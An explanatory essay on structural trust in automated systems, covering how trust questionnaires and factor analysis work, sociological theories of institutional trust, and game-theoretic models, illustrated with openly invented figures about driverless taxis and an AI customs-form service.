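# Structural trust: confidence in norms, laws and institutions as a part of trust in automated systems

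## Trust in machines and how questionnaires measure it

Structural trust is the belief that a machine, or the people and companies behind it, will keep to the norms, agreements and laws that its user expects. Researchers who study automated systems consider it alongside the more familiar belief that the system does its job well. One belief can be true while the other is false, as when a navigation app finds the fastest route every time but its maker sells data on users' movements in breach of its own privacy policy. Much of the evidence on whether people hold these beliefs as two separate attitudes or have one general feeling of confidence comes from questionnaires.

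### Attitude, intention and use

Trusting an automated system roughly means being ready to rely on it when something could go wrong. Kohn, de Visser and colleagues (2021), in *Measurement of Trust in Automation*, use the field's usual definition of trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. They argue that without uncertainty or risk, certainty and control replace trust. For example, people don't need to trust a calculator with a sum they can do in their head. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, explain that trust matters in practice because it guides people's reliance on systems too complicated for them to understand completely.

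Researchers have long disagreed about whether trust is an attitude or an intention. Lee and See call it an attitude, while an equally popular definition, which Mayer, Davis and Schoorman wrote for organisations in 1995, makes it an intention. *Trust Us*, a paper that tries to reconcile the two, proposes that a person forms the intention by weighing the attitude against the perceived risk. Actual use is a further step. For example, a would-be passenger may think well of a driverless taxi (attitude), decide not to ride because the road is icy (intention), and then get in anyway because the last train has gone (use).

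Theories of technology acceptance hold that attitude shapes intention and intention shapes behaviour, as Li, Wu and colleagues (2024) describe in *Developing trustworthy artificial intelligence*. But behaviour does not always follow attitude. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, use "trust" only for what people feel and "reliance" only for what observers can see them do, and they point out that someone with little trust in a system may still have to depend on it. The students interviewed in *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) said that AI systems invent facts and are weak at mathematics, but they still used them heavily, partly because asking a human expert risked embarrassment.

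*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports a correlation of .425 between answers to a trust questionnaire and following the AI's recommendation, which leaves more than four fifths of the variation in behaviour unexplained. This figure needs care, because the same study reports negative correlations between the trust answers and agreement with the AI in each of its three explanation conditions (−.35, −.17 and −.35). Trust questionnaires measure attitudes, so they provide only indirect evidence about whether people will use an automated system.

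### Several beliefs about one taxi

The passenger's trust has several parts. Performance-based trust is the belief that the car can reliably handle driving tasks, such as noticing a cyclist, braking in time and finding a way round a blocked lane. *Converging Measures and an Emergent Model* (Razin and Feigh, 2023), a review of trust questionnaires, calls this capability-based trust. The review defines affective trust as the belief that the system will support the user's own goals. A passenger who lacks it suspects that the car will take a longer route because longer routes earn more. Structural trust is a separate belief, in this case that the car will stay under the speed limit and that the company will charge the fare it quoted. General trust is the overall verdict, which researchers measure by asking directly, "Do you trust this taxi?"

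Early models of trust in automation dealt almost entirely with performance. According to Li and colleagues, trust came to include expectations about ethics and legal compliance as AI systems took on work beyond repetitive tasks. Different dimensions of trust may also affect behaviour differently. In *Personalized to Persuade* (2026), an experiment with a conversational AI that gave advice, trust in the AI's competence was the only dimension with a significant positive effect on reliance, a pattern that a single trust score would have obscured. The effect was fairly weak (standardised coefficient = .209, p = .040).

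But anyone can draw distinctions on paper. The harder job is to show that people's answers follow them.

### From statements to factors

Researchers cannot observe attitudes, so they infer them from answers that rise and fall together. A factor is the unobserved variable that would explain such a pattern. *Best Practices for Developing and Validating Scales* (Boateng, Neilands and colleagues, 2018) describes the usual way to identify one.

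Researchers developing a questionnaire first write statements, called items, that people can agree or disagree with. Boateng and colleagues recommend writing at least twice as many as the final questionnaire needs, because many will turn out to be poor. Experts check whether the items cover the concept, and a few interviewees think aloud while answering, which reveals wording that people misread. Researchers then give the items to a larger sample. The common advice is to use ten respondents per item, or 200 to 300 people.

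Exploratory factor analysis looks for a small number of factors that could have produced the correlations between all the items, without the researcher specifying which items belong together. It gives each item a loading on every factor. When an item belongs to only one factor, its loading is its correlation with that factor, and the square of the loading is the share of the item's variation that the factor accounts for. A loading of .30 therefore means that the factor accounts for 9 per cent of the item's variation, which Boateng and colleagues consider inadequate. They report a common recommendation to keep items with loadings of .40 or higher. Items that load on two factors are candidates for removal.

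An exploratory analysis will always find some structure, even if that structure exists only in one sample. The last step is therefore confirmatory factor analysis, ideally with a new sample of people. The researcher specifies in advance which item belongs to which factor, normally fixes every other loading at zero, and checks how closely the correlations implied by this model match the observed ones. Two common indices of fit are the RMSEA, which should be no higher than about .06, and the CFI, which should be at least .95.

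*Beyond AI Literacy* (2026), a review of questionnaires on generative AI, describes a recent scale that followed this sequence properly. Hou and colleagues built it to measure how people rely on generative AI when solving problems. They found four factors in an exploratory analysis of 800 responses, then tested those factors on 730 responses they had held back and on 1,173 more from a different activity. Boateng and colleagues complain that many scale builders stop after the exploratory step, when they have only a hypothesis.

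### Six items, with invented numbers

Suppose a researcher writes six statements about the driverless taxi. Three concern accuracy:

- The taxi recognises pedestrians correctly.
- The taxi judges distances correctly.
- The taxi finds the right address.

Three concern rule-keeping:

- The taxi stays within the speed limit.
- The company charges the fare it quoted.
- The company handles cabin recordings as the law requires.

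People in two hypothetical towns rate each item from 1 (disagree) to 7 (agree). The figures below are invented to keep the arithmetic short. In both towns, every item loads .80 on its own factor, so any two items on the same factor correlate at .80 × .80 = .64. The towns differ only in how strongly answers about accuracy correlate with answers about rule-keeping.

| Invented figures | Town A | Town B |
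|---|---|---|
| Correlation between two items of the same group | .64 | .64 |
| Correlation between an accuracy item and a rule-keeping item | .32 | .58 |
| Cronbach's alpha, three rule-keeping items | .84 | .84 |
| Cronbach's alpha, all six items together | .83 | .90 |
| Correlation between the two factors | .50 | .91 |
| Average variance extracted, each factor | .64 | .64 |
| Squared correlation between the factors | .25 | .82 |

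Cronbach's alpha is the standard index of internal consistency, meaning how closely a set of items agree. For items on a common scale it depends on just two things, the number of items *k* and their average correlation *r̄*:

$$\alpha = \frac{k\,\bar r}{1 + (k-1)\,\bar r}$$

For the three rule-keeping items that gives (3 × .64) / (1 + 2 × .64) = 1.92 / 2.28, or .84. Razin and Feigh ask for more than .7 from an experimental scale and more than .8 from an established one, so .84 is respectable. (Too high is also bad. Above .95, or even .9 on a stricter view, the items are probably repeating one another.)

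The rule-keeping items have an alpha of .84 in both towns. In Town A, people who think the taxi is accurate are only somewhat more likely to think the company honest, while in Town B the two beliefs are nearly one belief. Alpha doesn't reflect this difference because the formula for the rule-keeping items uses only the correlations among those three items, not their correlations with the accuracy items. Readers therefore can't tell from a report that "the structural trust items had an alpha of .84" which town it describes.

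A high alpha also doesn't show that a set of items measures one thing. The six items in Town A have two factors by construction, yet alpha for all six together is .83. Cortina (1993), in *What Is Coefficient Alpha?*, made this point with two correlation tables. In one, four items all correlate at .30. In the other, the items form two pairs that correlate at .70 within each pair and .10 across pairs. Alpha is .63 in both. Cortina also calculated that six items split between two unrelated dimensions can reach .70 if the items within each dimension correlate at .70. Alpha also rises as items are added, even if the average correlation stays the same. An alpha of .80 requires an average correlation of .57 with three items but only .28 with ten.

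### Testing whether two factors are distinct

The two towns differ in discriminant validity, the evidence that two measures capture different things. In *An Updated Guideline for Assessing Discriminant Validity*, Rönkkö and Cho (2022) define it by whether the correlation between the measures, after correction for measurement error, is low enough for them to count as different. Without the correction, random error in the answers lowers the correlations and makes factors look more distinct than they are. In Town B, a rule-keeping item correlates with an accuracy item at .58, which looks moderate. But two items from the same group correlate at only .64, and dividing .58 by .64 gives a correlation of .91 between the factors.

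The best-known test is the Fornell–Larcker criterion, from 1981. It compares a factor's average variance extracted with the squared correlation between the two factors. The average variance extracted is the mean of the squared loadings, here .80² = .64, so the factor accounts for 64 per cent of the variation in its typical item. The squared correlation is the proportion of variation the factors share with each other. A factor passes if its average variance extracted is larger, on the reasoning that it should have more in common with its own items than with another factor. Town A passes easily (.64 against .25), but Town B fails (.64 against .82).

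The Fornell–Larcker test is popular but probably too strict. Pieters, Baumgartner and Pieters (2025), in *Improving the Discriminant Validation of Multi-Item Scales*, found it in 43 of 79 scale-development articles from leading marketing journals, and they want researchers to drop it. They object that the average variance extracted describes a single average item, while researchers need to assess the whole scale, which is more reliable than a typical item. They propose comparing the factor correlation with the square root of the scale's overall reliability instead. When they reanalysed published scales, 16 of 20 comparisons failed the Fornell–Larcker test, but 9 of those 16 had statistical support under the replacement.

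Town B shows how the verdict can shift. The reliability of each three-item scale is .84, its square root is .92, and the factor correlation of .91 is only about .01 lower. In a survey of ordinary size, sampling error would be much larger than that difference. Rönkkö and Cho treat discriminant validity as a matter of degree and would class a correlation of .91 as a moderate problem, which seems a fairer description of Town B than either "pass" or "fail". A pair of factors in the trust literature that passes the Fornell–Larcker test has therefore met a strict standard, sampling error aside, but a pair that fails it may still be distinct.

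Researchers disagree about which analysis best establishes a questionnaire's validity. Razin and Feigh treat a fully reported exploratory analysis as the gold standard and accept a confirmatory one if that is missing. Pieters and colleagues consider exploratory analysis unsuitable for testing whether two kinds of trust are separate, since it does not fully correct for measurement error and a common version of it forces the factors to be uncorrelated. On this narrow question, Pieters and colleagues have the better case, because a method that assumes a correlation of zero cannot estimate it.

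### No items, no factor

These results all depend on which statements someone chose to write. In Town A, the two beliefs are distinct, but if the three rule-keeping items are deleted, the analysis returns one factor with an alpha of .84, and "trust in the taxi" appears to be a single attitude about accuracy. The townspeople's beliefs about the company have not changed, but the survey no longer includes the items that measured them.

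Putting back one rule-keeping item does not help much, because a factor is something that several items share. The item would correlate at .32 with each accuracy item and load at .40 on the accuracy factor. That is just enough to meet the usual cut-off, so the researcher would keep it as a rather poor measure of accuracy. Boateng and colleagues use the term "construct underrepresentation" for the general fault of a scale being too narrow to capture important parts of its concept.

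Three statements in nearly the same words will correlate highly because of their wording, and Razin and Feigh warn that such clusters can inflate alpha and produce invalid factors. For the same reason, they are wary of any factor that merely separates negative statements from positive ones.

Both problems apply to a twelve-item trust questionnaire that *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) used after each task. One item is "The system has integrity". Two others, on deception and underhandedness, also relate to honesty, but they belong to a block of five negative statements, so if they cluster, the reason may be their negativity. The remaining items concern such things as dependability, security and familiarity. None of the twelve is about a company, a contract, a law or a regulator, so the answers could not reveal a factor for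 confidence in those things, however many people responded.

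## What structural trust means and what it leaves out

Sociologists studied how people come to rely on strangers long before anyone surveyed the users of automated systems. Their work supplied most of the vocabulary for describing beliefs about companies, contracts, laws and regulators, which the twelve-item questionnaire missed. They also left some disagreements unresolved, and these still affect what a survey of structural trust measures.

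### Relying on strangers

The American sociologist Talcott Parsons explained trust through shared norms. In Frederiksen's summary, patients can trust doctors because both hold the same values, which makes the doctor's conduct predictable. Parsons added that shared values are worthless if the doctor is incompetent or undependable.

*Trust as a Social Reality* (Lewis and Weigert, 1985) describes the distinction between personal trust and system trust that the German sociologist Niklas Luhmann drew in a 1979 book. Personal trust rests on an emotional bond and is protected by the pain that a betrayal would cause both sides. System trust is trust that official sanctions and safeguards, above all the law, will work. People buy an appliance from a sales assistant they have never met because a corporation backs the warranty, and they sell a house to a stranger because the state will enforce the contract.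 Modern life involves too many such dealings for anyone to build a personal bond each time.

System trust needs little information. According to Lewis and Weigert, it is enough that everything seems to be in order. Nobody can prepare for every possible future, so people act as if some of the bad ones will not happen. This goes beyond what their evidence warrants, and they do it partly because they assume that everyone else does too. A passenger who gets into a driverless taxi has probably not read the operator's licence, but trusts the car because it has a logo and a number plate and other people are riding in similar ones.

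Lewis and Weigert argued that trust belongs to relationships and groups, not to isolated individuals, and criticised psychologists for reducing it to what a scale can measure. If they are right, system trust might show in how a whole town behaves, for example when people take taxis without asking the company for references, yet hardly register in any one person's questionnaire answers. Surveys can still be useful, since people have opinions about courts and companies and can report them, but a weak factor in a survey would be poor evidence that institutions matter little.

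Luhmann (2000) gives a reason why such beliefs might stay in the background. In *Familiarity, Confidence, Trust*, he distinguishes confidence from trust by whether a person sees an alternative. People who leave home each morning without a weapon are confident. They do not consider going armed, and if something bad happens they blame the outside world. Parents who hire a babysitter are trusting, because they could have stayed at home and will regret the decision if it goes badly. The distinction does not depend on how likely the bad outcome is.

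In Luhmann's scheme, a pedestrian crossing a street full of driverless taxis has confidence in the traffic laws, while a passenger who books one trusts the operator. The same relationship can also switch between confidence and trust. Luhmann points out that people can see a visit to the doctor as unavoidable confidence in the medical system or as a risky choice of their own. He would probably classify much of what researchers now call structural trust as confidence.

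### Licences, audits and their limits

Lynne Zucker studied trust historically in a 1986 chapter on the United States between 1840 and 1920, which Bachmann and Zaheer later reprinted in *Landmark Papers on Trust*. Shapiro (1987), in *The Social Control of Impersonal Trust*, credits Zucker with showing how migration, long-distance exchange and the rapid turnover of firms undermined trust built on personal dealings. McKnight and Chervany (2000), in *What is Trust?*, recount Zucker's explanation that licensing, auditing, laws and enforcement bodies let Americans deal with strangers, because the other party either was afraid to harm them or would be punished for it. In this original idea of institution-based trust, people rely on someone because of the setting and need to know little about the person.

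Shapiro was less reassured by these institutions. *The Social Control of Impersonal Trust* is about agents, meaning people and organisations that act on behalf of others, such as stockbrokers, surgeons and pension funds. Shapiro uses "trust" to mean an arrangement rather than an attitude. A client trusts an agent by handing over resources, authority or responsibility in return for an uncertain future benefit, whatever the client's state of mind. Trust is impersonal to the extent that the agent is faceless and replaceable and the client cannot specify, inspect, judge or restrain the agent's work, which is largely the taxi passenger's position.

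Contracts solve less of the problem than one might expect. People depend on dozens of agents a day, from the water company to the makers of their breakfast cereal, and cannot negotiate with each. A single agent may also serve many clients who want conflicting things. Clients often hire an agent precisely because they don't know enough to write the instructions, and many could not tell whether the agent had followed them anyway. (The dead, Shapiro observes, cannot check on their executors.)

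Societies therefore add what Shapiro calls guardians of trust, such as codes of conduct, entry requirements, inspectors and insurance schemes. But the guardians are also strangers whom their clients have to trust. When a guardian fails, people sometimes respond by placing even more trust, for instance by appointing another body to watch it. So a survey item such as "The regulator protects me" is a statement of trust in a particular organisation, whose competence and honesty respondents may doubt.

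### Institutions as beliefs

Management researchers turned these social arrangements into something a survey could measure. In *The Meanings of Trust*, McKnight and Chervany had earlier sorted the definitions of trust in sixty articles and books, and labelled one group "impersonal/structural". In those definitions, trust rests on social or institutional structures, such as banking regulations, and is a property of the institution rather than of anyone's mind. McKnight and Chervany also called this group "structural trust" in passing, well before Razin and Feigh gave the phrase a different meaning.

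*What is Trust?* moved the concept into people's heads, with an acknowledgement that some sociologists might "cringe". There, institution-based trust is a person's belief that the conditions for a good outcome are in place. McKnight and Chervany divide it into two parts:

- Structural assurance is the belief that success is likely because of guarantees, contracts, regulations, promises, legal recourse or procedures. An internet shopper has it when he or she believes that the law and encryption protect credit card details.
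- Situational normality is the belief that success is likely because the situation is normal or favourable.

The second part, situational normality, comes from the sociologist Harold Garfinkel, who found that people stop trusting others when a situation becomes strange. In one of his experiments, someone mentioned having had a flat tyre, the experimenter asked what that meant, and the speaker became hostile. A taxi company that asked passengers to pay in gift cards would lack situational normality, even if consumer law protected them well.

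McKnight and Chervany separate honesty from structural assurance. They list competence, benevolence, integrity and predictability as beliefs about the other party, and count honesty, reliability and dependability under integrity. The belief that a company keeps its word is therefore about its integrity, while the belief that a court would make it do so is structural assurance. The boundary is not perfect, because their list of assurances includes promises, and the value of a promise depends on who makes it.

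Israelsen (2017), in *I can assure you [...] that it's going to be all right*, argued that McKnight and Chervany's model, which they had applied to online shopping, also fits people's relationships with artificial agents. But Israelsen uses "assurance" differently, to mean any property or behaviour of the agent that raises or lowers the user's trust, such as an unmanned vehicle reporting its own probability of success. An "assurance" in the AI literature may therefore have nothing to do with law.

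### Razin and Feigh's definition

Structural trust, as Razin and Feigh define it, depends on the user's moral and legal expectations. A company could therefore obey every law and still lose structural trust by selling data that its customers assumed were private. Structural trust also includes the user's beliefs about why the trusted party complies, whether from a sense of honour or because of outside pressure.

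They separate this from structural assurance, which in their view concerns only regulatory and institutional mechanisms. It leaves out what moves the trusted party and whether that party is likely to comply. Three imaginary taxi passengers show the difference:

- Ana thinks the company is greedy but that the regulator would shut it down for overcharging. She expects to pay the quoted fare.
- Ben thinks the regulator is useless but that decent people run the company. He also expects to pay the quoted fare.
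- Chloe expects the company to overcharge her and a court to give her the money back.

Ana and Ben both have structural trust, at least about fares, and Ana and Chloe both have structural assurance. Structural assurance covers a narrower subject, but it isn't just a part of structural trust, because Chloe has it without expecting the company to behave well.

Razin and Feigh avoid the word "integrity" because it could mean either a quality the company has or one the user believes it has. The distinction is real, since a dishonest company can have customers who trust it. But it is a weaker objection to existing scales, because McKnight and Chervany also define integrity as a belief, and Razin and Feigh list factors called integrity, honesty and fairness as other names for structural trust. A more important difference is that a user can have structural trust in a company without believing it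 has integrity. Ana believes the company has none, but its fear of the regulator is enough for her to trust it.

Affective trust concerns the user's own goals. Razin and Feigh describe it as personal and particular, while structural trust is about fairness and equal treatment among strangers. A passenger who is late for a flight might want the taxi to speed. If it stays within the speed limit, it justifies her structural trust but does little for her affective trust.

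Honesty and loyalty can belong to either kind of trust, and Razin and Feigh concede that some sets of questions cannot distinguish the two. Some researchers combine the two kinds as "relation-based trust".

Razin and Feigh trace the contrast back to Luhmann and present structural trust as a generalized form of personal trust. The link to Luhmann seems looser than that. Lewis and Weigert describe system trust as trust in courts and safeguards, which is closer to structural assurance. The expectation that the other party will follow shared norms comes more from Parsons.

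### Machine, company or court

Their definition also leaves open who or what the trusted party is. People can have structural trust in a taxi in the sense that it can keep to a speed limit, but honour, shame and fear of punishment are harder to attribute to a car. Razin and Feigh describe honour and fear of sanction as motives in humans. They also warn against calling affective trust "benevolence", because the word may imply that a machine is kind, and the same caution seems to apply to words like "honour" and "shame". For a taxi, at least, the part of the definition that covers these motives makes sense only if the trusted party includes the people who build and run the taxi.

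*The Meanings of Trust* illustrates the older, institutional sense of the term with trust in the judicial system to uphold contract law. In this sense, the passenger trusts the court to hold the taxi company to its contract, rather than trusting the company itself. Shapiro's account of guardians adds regulators, auditors and insurers to the institutions people trust.

People can hold different opinions of each of these parties. A scale that mixes "The taxi obeys traffic law", "The company honours refunds" and "The courts are fair" may therefore split into factors by party, even if the researcher meant to measure one kind of trust. If the items form a single factor instead, the reason might be that respondents have a generally positive view of authority. Naming the party in every item helps, but researchers would still need several items about each party to tell these possibilities apart.

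### Part of trust, cause of trust or substitute

Razin and Feigh class structural trust as a form of "actual trust", along with capability-based and affective trust. They class situational normality as an antecedent, a factor that helps to produce trust. They call factors further downstream in the statistical models trust and those further upstream antecedents, but admit that the line is not sharp. Structural trust lies upstream of general trust, which it helps to predict, so by their own rule one could equally well call it an antecedent. McKnight and Chervany avoid the choice by treating institution-based trust as a type of trust that also makes people more willing to rely on a particular vendor.

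Whether structural trust is part of trust or a cause of it affects how researchers interpret a change in structural trust. Suppose a new law requires the taxi company to refund overcharges within a day, and passengers become more confident that it will charge them correctly. If structural trust is part of trust, one component of their trust in the taxi has risen by definition. If it is a cause, a researcher has to measure their trust in the taxi separately to find out whether it has risen too. Correlations between questionnaire answers are compatible with both views.

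Some sociologists hold that institutions do neither and instead make trust unnecessary. Shapiro attributes this view to Mark Granovetter, who argued that personal relationships are the main source of trust in economic life and that arrangements such as contracts are a substitute for trust. Chloe's case seems to fit this view, because if her refund is certain, she has little at stake and hardly needs to trust the company about fares.

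Shapiro replies that only measures that virtually eliminate dependence and uncertainty can replace trust, while anything weaker, from familiarity to the threat of punishment, is an attempt to induce it. Möllering (2005) similarly argues that established rules, roles and routines can make trust fairly easy, but that it always depends on a leap of faith. For driverless taxis, Shapiro's case is stronger than Granovetter's. A court cannot undo a crash, so passengers must still trust the company with their safety even when legal protection is excellent. Granovetter's view still matters for surveys, because people whose protection is nearly complete may sincerely report that they rely heavily on a company but have little trust in it.

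### Where reputation belongs

Razin and Feigh treat reputation as part of familiarity, an antecedent of trust that covers both direct experience of a vendor, product or brand and what people hear from others. They note that researchers may overlook familiarity in academic laboratories, where a newly developed system has no brand.

*Trust and Institutions* (2007), a paper on relationships between organisations, takes a broader view of institution-based trust, discussing reputation as a non-legal institution alongside legal norms and contracts. Razin and Feigh are not entirely consistent on this point. When they argue that laboratory researchers should not ignore structural trust, they mention branding first among real-world matters, followed by attitudes towards technology companies, regulation and insurance liability.

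Shapiro's analysis gives some support to the narrower view. It treats choosing an agent with a known reputation as a way of making the relationship more personal, second best to having dealt with the agent before. A reputation belongs to one company, whereas contract law covers its competitors too. But a company can lose its good name, so it may behave well to protect it, just as it does to protect its licence.

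Each side is right about a different belief. "People speak well of this company" is second-hand information. "This company would not risk its good name by overcharging" is an expectation that the company will follow the rules, together with a motive for doing so. Razin and Feigh's definition covers the second belief because it allows for outside pressures. An item such as "The company has a good reputation" does not distinguish the two. It also does not specify what the reputation is for, and a company well known for smooth driving could still have a bad reputation for billing.

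Reputation is therefore better treated as one source of both structural and performance-based trust than as a component of structural trust. If confidence in laws, contracts and company reputation forms a single factor, that factor would, in Razin and Feigh's terms, combine structural assurance with familiarity. It could exist even if structural trust as they define it did not form a factor.

### Eight statements under three definitions

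The table applies the rival definitions to eight invented survey statements. The last column shows whether each statement falls under the broad usage, which groups together confidence in laws, contracts and reputation.

| Statement | McKnight and Chervany | Razin and Feigh | Laws, contracts and reputation |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company charges the fare it quoted. | Integrity | Structural trust | No |
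| The taxi stays within the speed limit. | Integrity or predictability | Structural trust | No |
| If the company overcharges me, I can get my money back. | Structural assurance | Structural assurance | Yes |
| Fear of losing its licence keeps the company honest. | Structural assurance | Structural trust | Yes |
| The courts in this country treat customers fairly. | Structural assurance | Faith in institutions | Yes |
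| The company has a good reputation. | No clear place | Familiarity | Yes |
| Booking this taxi works like booking any other. | Situational normality | Situational normality | No |
| The company chooses the route that suits me best. | Benevolence | Affective trust | No |

Razin and Feigh use "faith in institutions" for a general attitude that people have before they encounter any particular system. They would therefore separate an opinion about the country's courts from an opinion about the taxi company, even if the first strongly affects the second.

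The broad usage covers four of the eight statements, and Razin and Feigh's structural trust covers three. Only the statement about the licence falls under both. The overlap would be different with another eight statements, but two researchers could clearly both report measuring "structural trust" with almost no items in common. If one found a separate factor and the other did not, their results would not necessarily conflict.

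The licence statement is also the worst-written of the eight. It combines an expectation, that the company stays honest, with a reason, that it fears losing its licence. Ben, who expects honest treatment from decent people, would have to disagree with it, which would look like a lack of structural trust. Removing the reason leaves "The company stays honest", which is a better item but no longer mentions an institution, so it would not count as structural trust in the broad usage.

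The speed limit statement has a different weakness. It counts as structural trust under Razin and Feigh's definition because it concerns a law, but a passenger who agrees with it may be thinking of the company's respect for traffic law, or of a camera that reads road signs well.

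## How structural trust differs from trust in performance

Two passengers may expect a driverless taxi to keep to the speed limit for different reasons. One relies on the car's camera to read the signs, and would worry if it missed one. A passenger who relies on the company to obey the law would worry instead on learning that it had programmed its cars to speed when no police were around.

Razin and Feigh (2021), in *Committing to interdependence*, state that three earlier studies found structural trust to be an independent and internally consistent dimension of trust in machines. Researchers can establish this only from questionnaire results. But structural and performance-based trust could rest on different evidence and have different consequences even if most people never separated them.

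### What a hundred customs forms reveal

A shopkeeper might pay an AI service to fill in customs forms. If she finds errors in 10 of the first 100 forms, her best estimate of its accuracy is 90 per cent. If the errors are independent, a 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 84 to 96 per cent, and checking a few hundred more forms would narrow it.

She can't learn from those 100 forms whether the service sells her trade records to competitors, because they would look the same either way. She can learn slightly more about whether it pays compensation for errors, if she files claims. Ten claims paid out of ten would be encouraging, but a service that refuses a quarter of all claims would still pay ten in a row by chance about one time in eighteen. A company may also pay small claims to keep its customers happy and then fight a large one.

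Understanding the software would not help much either. *Trust in automation*, as *Development of a Chinese Human-Automation Trust Scale* (2024) summarises it, bases trust on a system's performance, process and purpose. Process is how the system works, and someone who understands it can better predict where errors will occur. But the shopkeeper still wouldn't know what the company does with her records.

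People who are subject to an automated decision usually see even less of the system than its users do. According to the European Commission's *AI Act* page, it is often impossible to find out why an AI system made a decision, which makes it hard to assess whether someone was treated unfairly, for example in hiring. A rejected job applicant sees only one decision, so she can't estimate the system's accuracy, let alone judge whether it complies with the law.

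Evidence for structural trust therefore comes mostly from elsewhere, such as court cases, audits, news reports, the contract and other customers' experiences. Much of it is second-hand, so the shopkeeper also has to judge whether whoever supplies it is reliable.

### Errors and breaches

Trust in performance can change within minutes. *The Effects of Interaction Conflicts, Levels of Automation, and Frequency of Automation* (2023) reports a study of 122 people whose trust fell significantly after automation errors. *Survey of Human Models for Verification of Human-Machine Systems* (2023) describes early experiments in which temporary errors reduced trust even though they had no lasting effect on the system's operation.

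Structural trust probably changes less often than trust in performance but in larger steps, because most uses of a system reveal nothing new about the norms, laws and institutions around it. People can also have structural trust before the system has any track record. Razin and Feigh report that drivers in one of their earlier studies rated human-driven and autonomous vehicles differently on performance but expected both to follow the same laws and norms. The drivers seem to have applied their existing expectations about the road to a new kind of car. This is decent evidence that the two kinds of trust can vary separately, but it doesn't directly show how fast either one changes.

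Structural trust changes in larger steps because a breach can be much stronger evidence than an error. Suppose the shopkeeper thinks it equally likely that her service is 90 per cent accurate or 80 per cent accurate. One wrong form is twice as likely from the worse service, so it raises the probability that she has that service from 50 to 67 per cent. Now suppose she thinks it equally likely that the company is honest or dishonest, and that an honest company would have a 1 per cent chance of selling her records, against 50 per cent for a dishonest one. If she learns of a sale, the probability that the company is dishonest rises from 50 to 98 per cent. These figures are invented, but they fit the common view that good systems make mistakes while honest companies rarely sell customers' records secretly.

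Hearing of no sale, however, is weak evidence of honesty if sales seldom come to light. Some events are also ambiguous. An overcharged passenger may not know whether the meter malfunctioned or the company cheated, and she may learn more from the company's response to her complaint than from the overcharge.

### Trust as a game

The incentives of the people behind a system might justify structural trust if watching the system can't. In *Toward Interactional Trust for Humans and Automation*, Razin and Feigh (2019) looked at the possible outcomes of one-to-one dealings to identify which of them require trust. The 2021 paper develops this approach with game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose.

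In a standard trust game, one party (the trustor) decides whether to rely on another (the trustee). If trusted, the trustee either keeps faith or betrays the trustor. The trustor does best if the trustee keeps faith, worst if the trustee betrays them, and in between if they don't rely on the trustee at all. The trustee prefers being trusted and keeping faith to not being trusted. Game theorists usually add a condition called temptation, under which a trusted trustee gains more by betraying than by keeping faith.

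When the trustee would gain more from betraying trust than from honouring it, a purely calculating trustor never trusts. She expects betrayal and stays out, so both sides miss a deal that would have benefited them. A large enough penalty for betrayal removes the temptation, and the same reasoning then leads her to trust.

Razin and Feigh illustrate this with a driver who can use a car's autonomous mode or steer manually. The payoffs include feelings and reputation as well as money. "Maker" means whoever bears the consequences on the car's side. This could also be an owner or insurer.

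| | The car works | The car fails |
|---|---|---|
| Driver uses autonomous mode | Driver 50, maker 30 | Driver −100, maker −50 |
| Driver steers manually | Driver −50, maker 20 | Driver 30, maker −10 |

The driver's −50 represents her regret at having an accident while steering when the car would have driven safely, and the 30 represents her satisfaction at having been right not to trust it. If she trusts the car, the maker is 80 points better off when it works than when it fails, because failure drives away customers and damages the maker's reputation. The maker also benefits from a working car if she steers manually. Razin and Feigh treat this kind of advantage as the trustee's commitment and regard structural trust as a key to judging it. Commitment in this sense depends on payoffs, so a maker can be strongly committed without having a conscience.

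They analyse the driver's position with interdependence theory, which the psychologists John Thibaut and Harold Kelley developed in the 1950s. It divides control over a person's results into three parts. After dividing the driver's payoffs by 100, the size of the largest, one gets:

- The driver's own control is her average result from trusting minus her average from not trusting: −0.25 − (−0.10) = −0.15.
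- The car's control over her is her average when it works minus her average when it fails: 0 − (−0.35) = 0.35.
- Joint control is her average when her choice suits the car's conduct minus her average when it doesn't: 0.40 − (−0.75) = 1.15.

The driver herself leans slightly against trusting, but matching her choice to what the car will do matters far more. Autonomous mode is the better bet if the car's chance of working exceeds 130/230, or about 57 per cent. She needs some belief about that chance, and the maker's 80 points give her a reason to think it is high.

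But the reason is weaker than it looks, because "the car fails" can mean either that the company broke a promise or that the car wasn't capable enough. An incentive can lead a company to keep a promise, and may lead it to buy a better camera, but it doesn't change whether a given camera can detect a cyclist in fog. Razin and Feigh acknowledge that the usual trust games leave out questions of capability. The theory is therefore much better suited to explaining structural trust than trust in performance.

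Their first experiment used data from a competition where 116 students played 240 games for money. Among the games that met their conditions for trust, predictions made by working backwards from the payoffs accounted for 97.6 per cent of the variance in how trustees behaved and 75.3 per cent of the variance in whether trustors trusted. Trustees nearly always chose what paid them best. One of the best predictors of trusting was the trustee's commitment, though in these games it could not be separated from the trustee's gain from cooperation.

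A second experiment did separate them. Sixty people each read eight scenarios, half involving machines, with a table of randomly generated payoffs. A model classified 70 per cent of their decisions correctly. It considered first the trustor's gain from coordination, then the trustee's commitment, and then an index of how far the trustee's power over the trustor's results exceeds the trustor's own. Results for machines and humans were very similar.

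Both experiments support the idea that people consider the other side's incentives when they can see them. But most participants in the second experiment said they had concentrated on the payoff table, and people using a new app don't get such a table. Neither experiment measured beliefs about laws or companies, so they can't show that such beliefs form a separate attitude.

### A contract and a fine

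The shopkeeper's case can show what structural trust is worth when performance stays fixed. Say a correct customs form saves her €100 and a wrong one costs her €400. With accuracy at 90 per cent, relying on the service is worth, on average per form,

$$0.9 \times 100 - 0.1 \times 400 = 50.$$

The company now offers a contract that pays her €300 for each wrong form. If the company is sure to honour it, the expected payment is 0.1 × €300 = €30, which raises the value of reliance to €80. Without the contract, the service would have to be 96 per cent accurate to be worth as much.

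If the company pays only a fraction *q* of valid claims, relying on the AI service is worth 50 + 30*q* euros per form. Suppose a human customs agent would be worth €70 per form after fees. The shopkeeper should then choose the AI service only if she expects the company to pay more than two thirds of her valid claims. Even if she tested a thousand forms and confirmed the 90 per cent figure exactly, she would still not know which to choose, because the test would not measure *q*.

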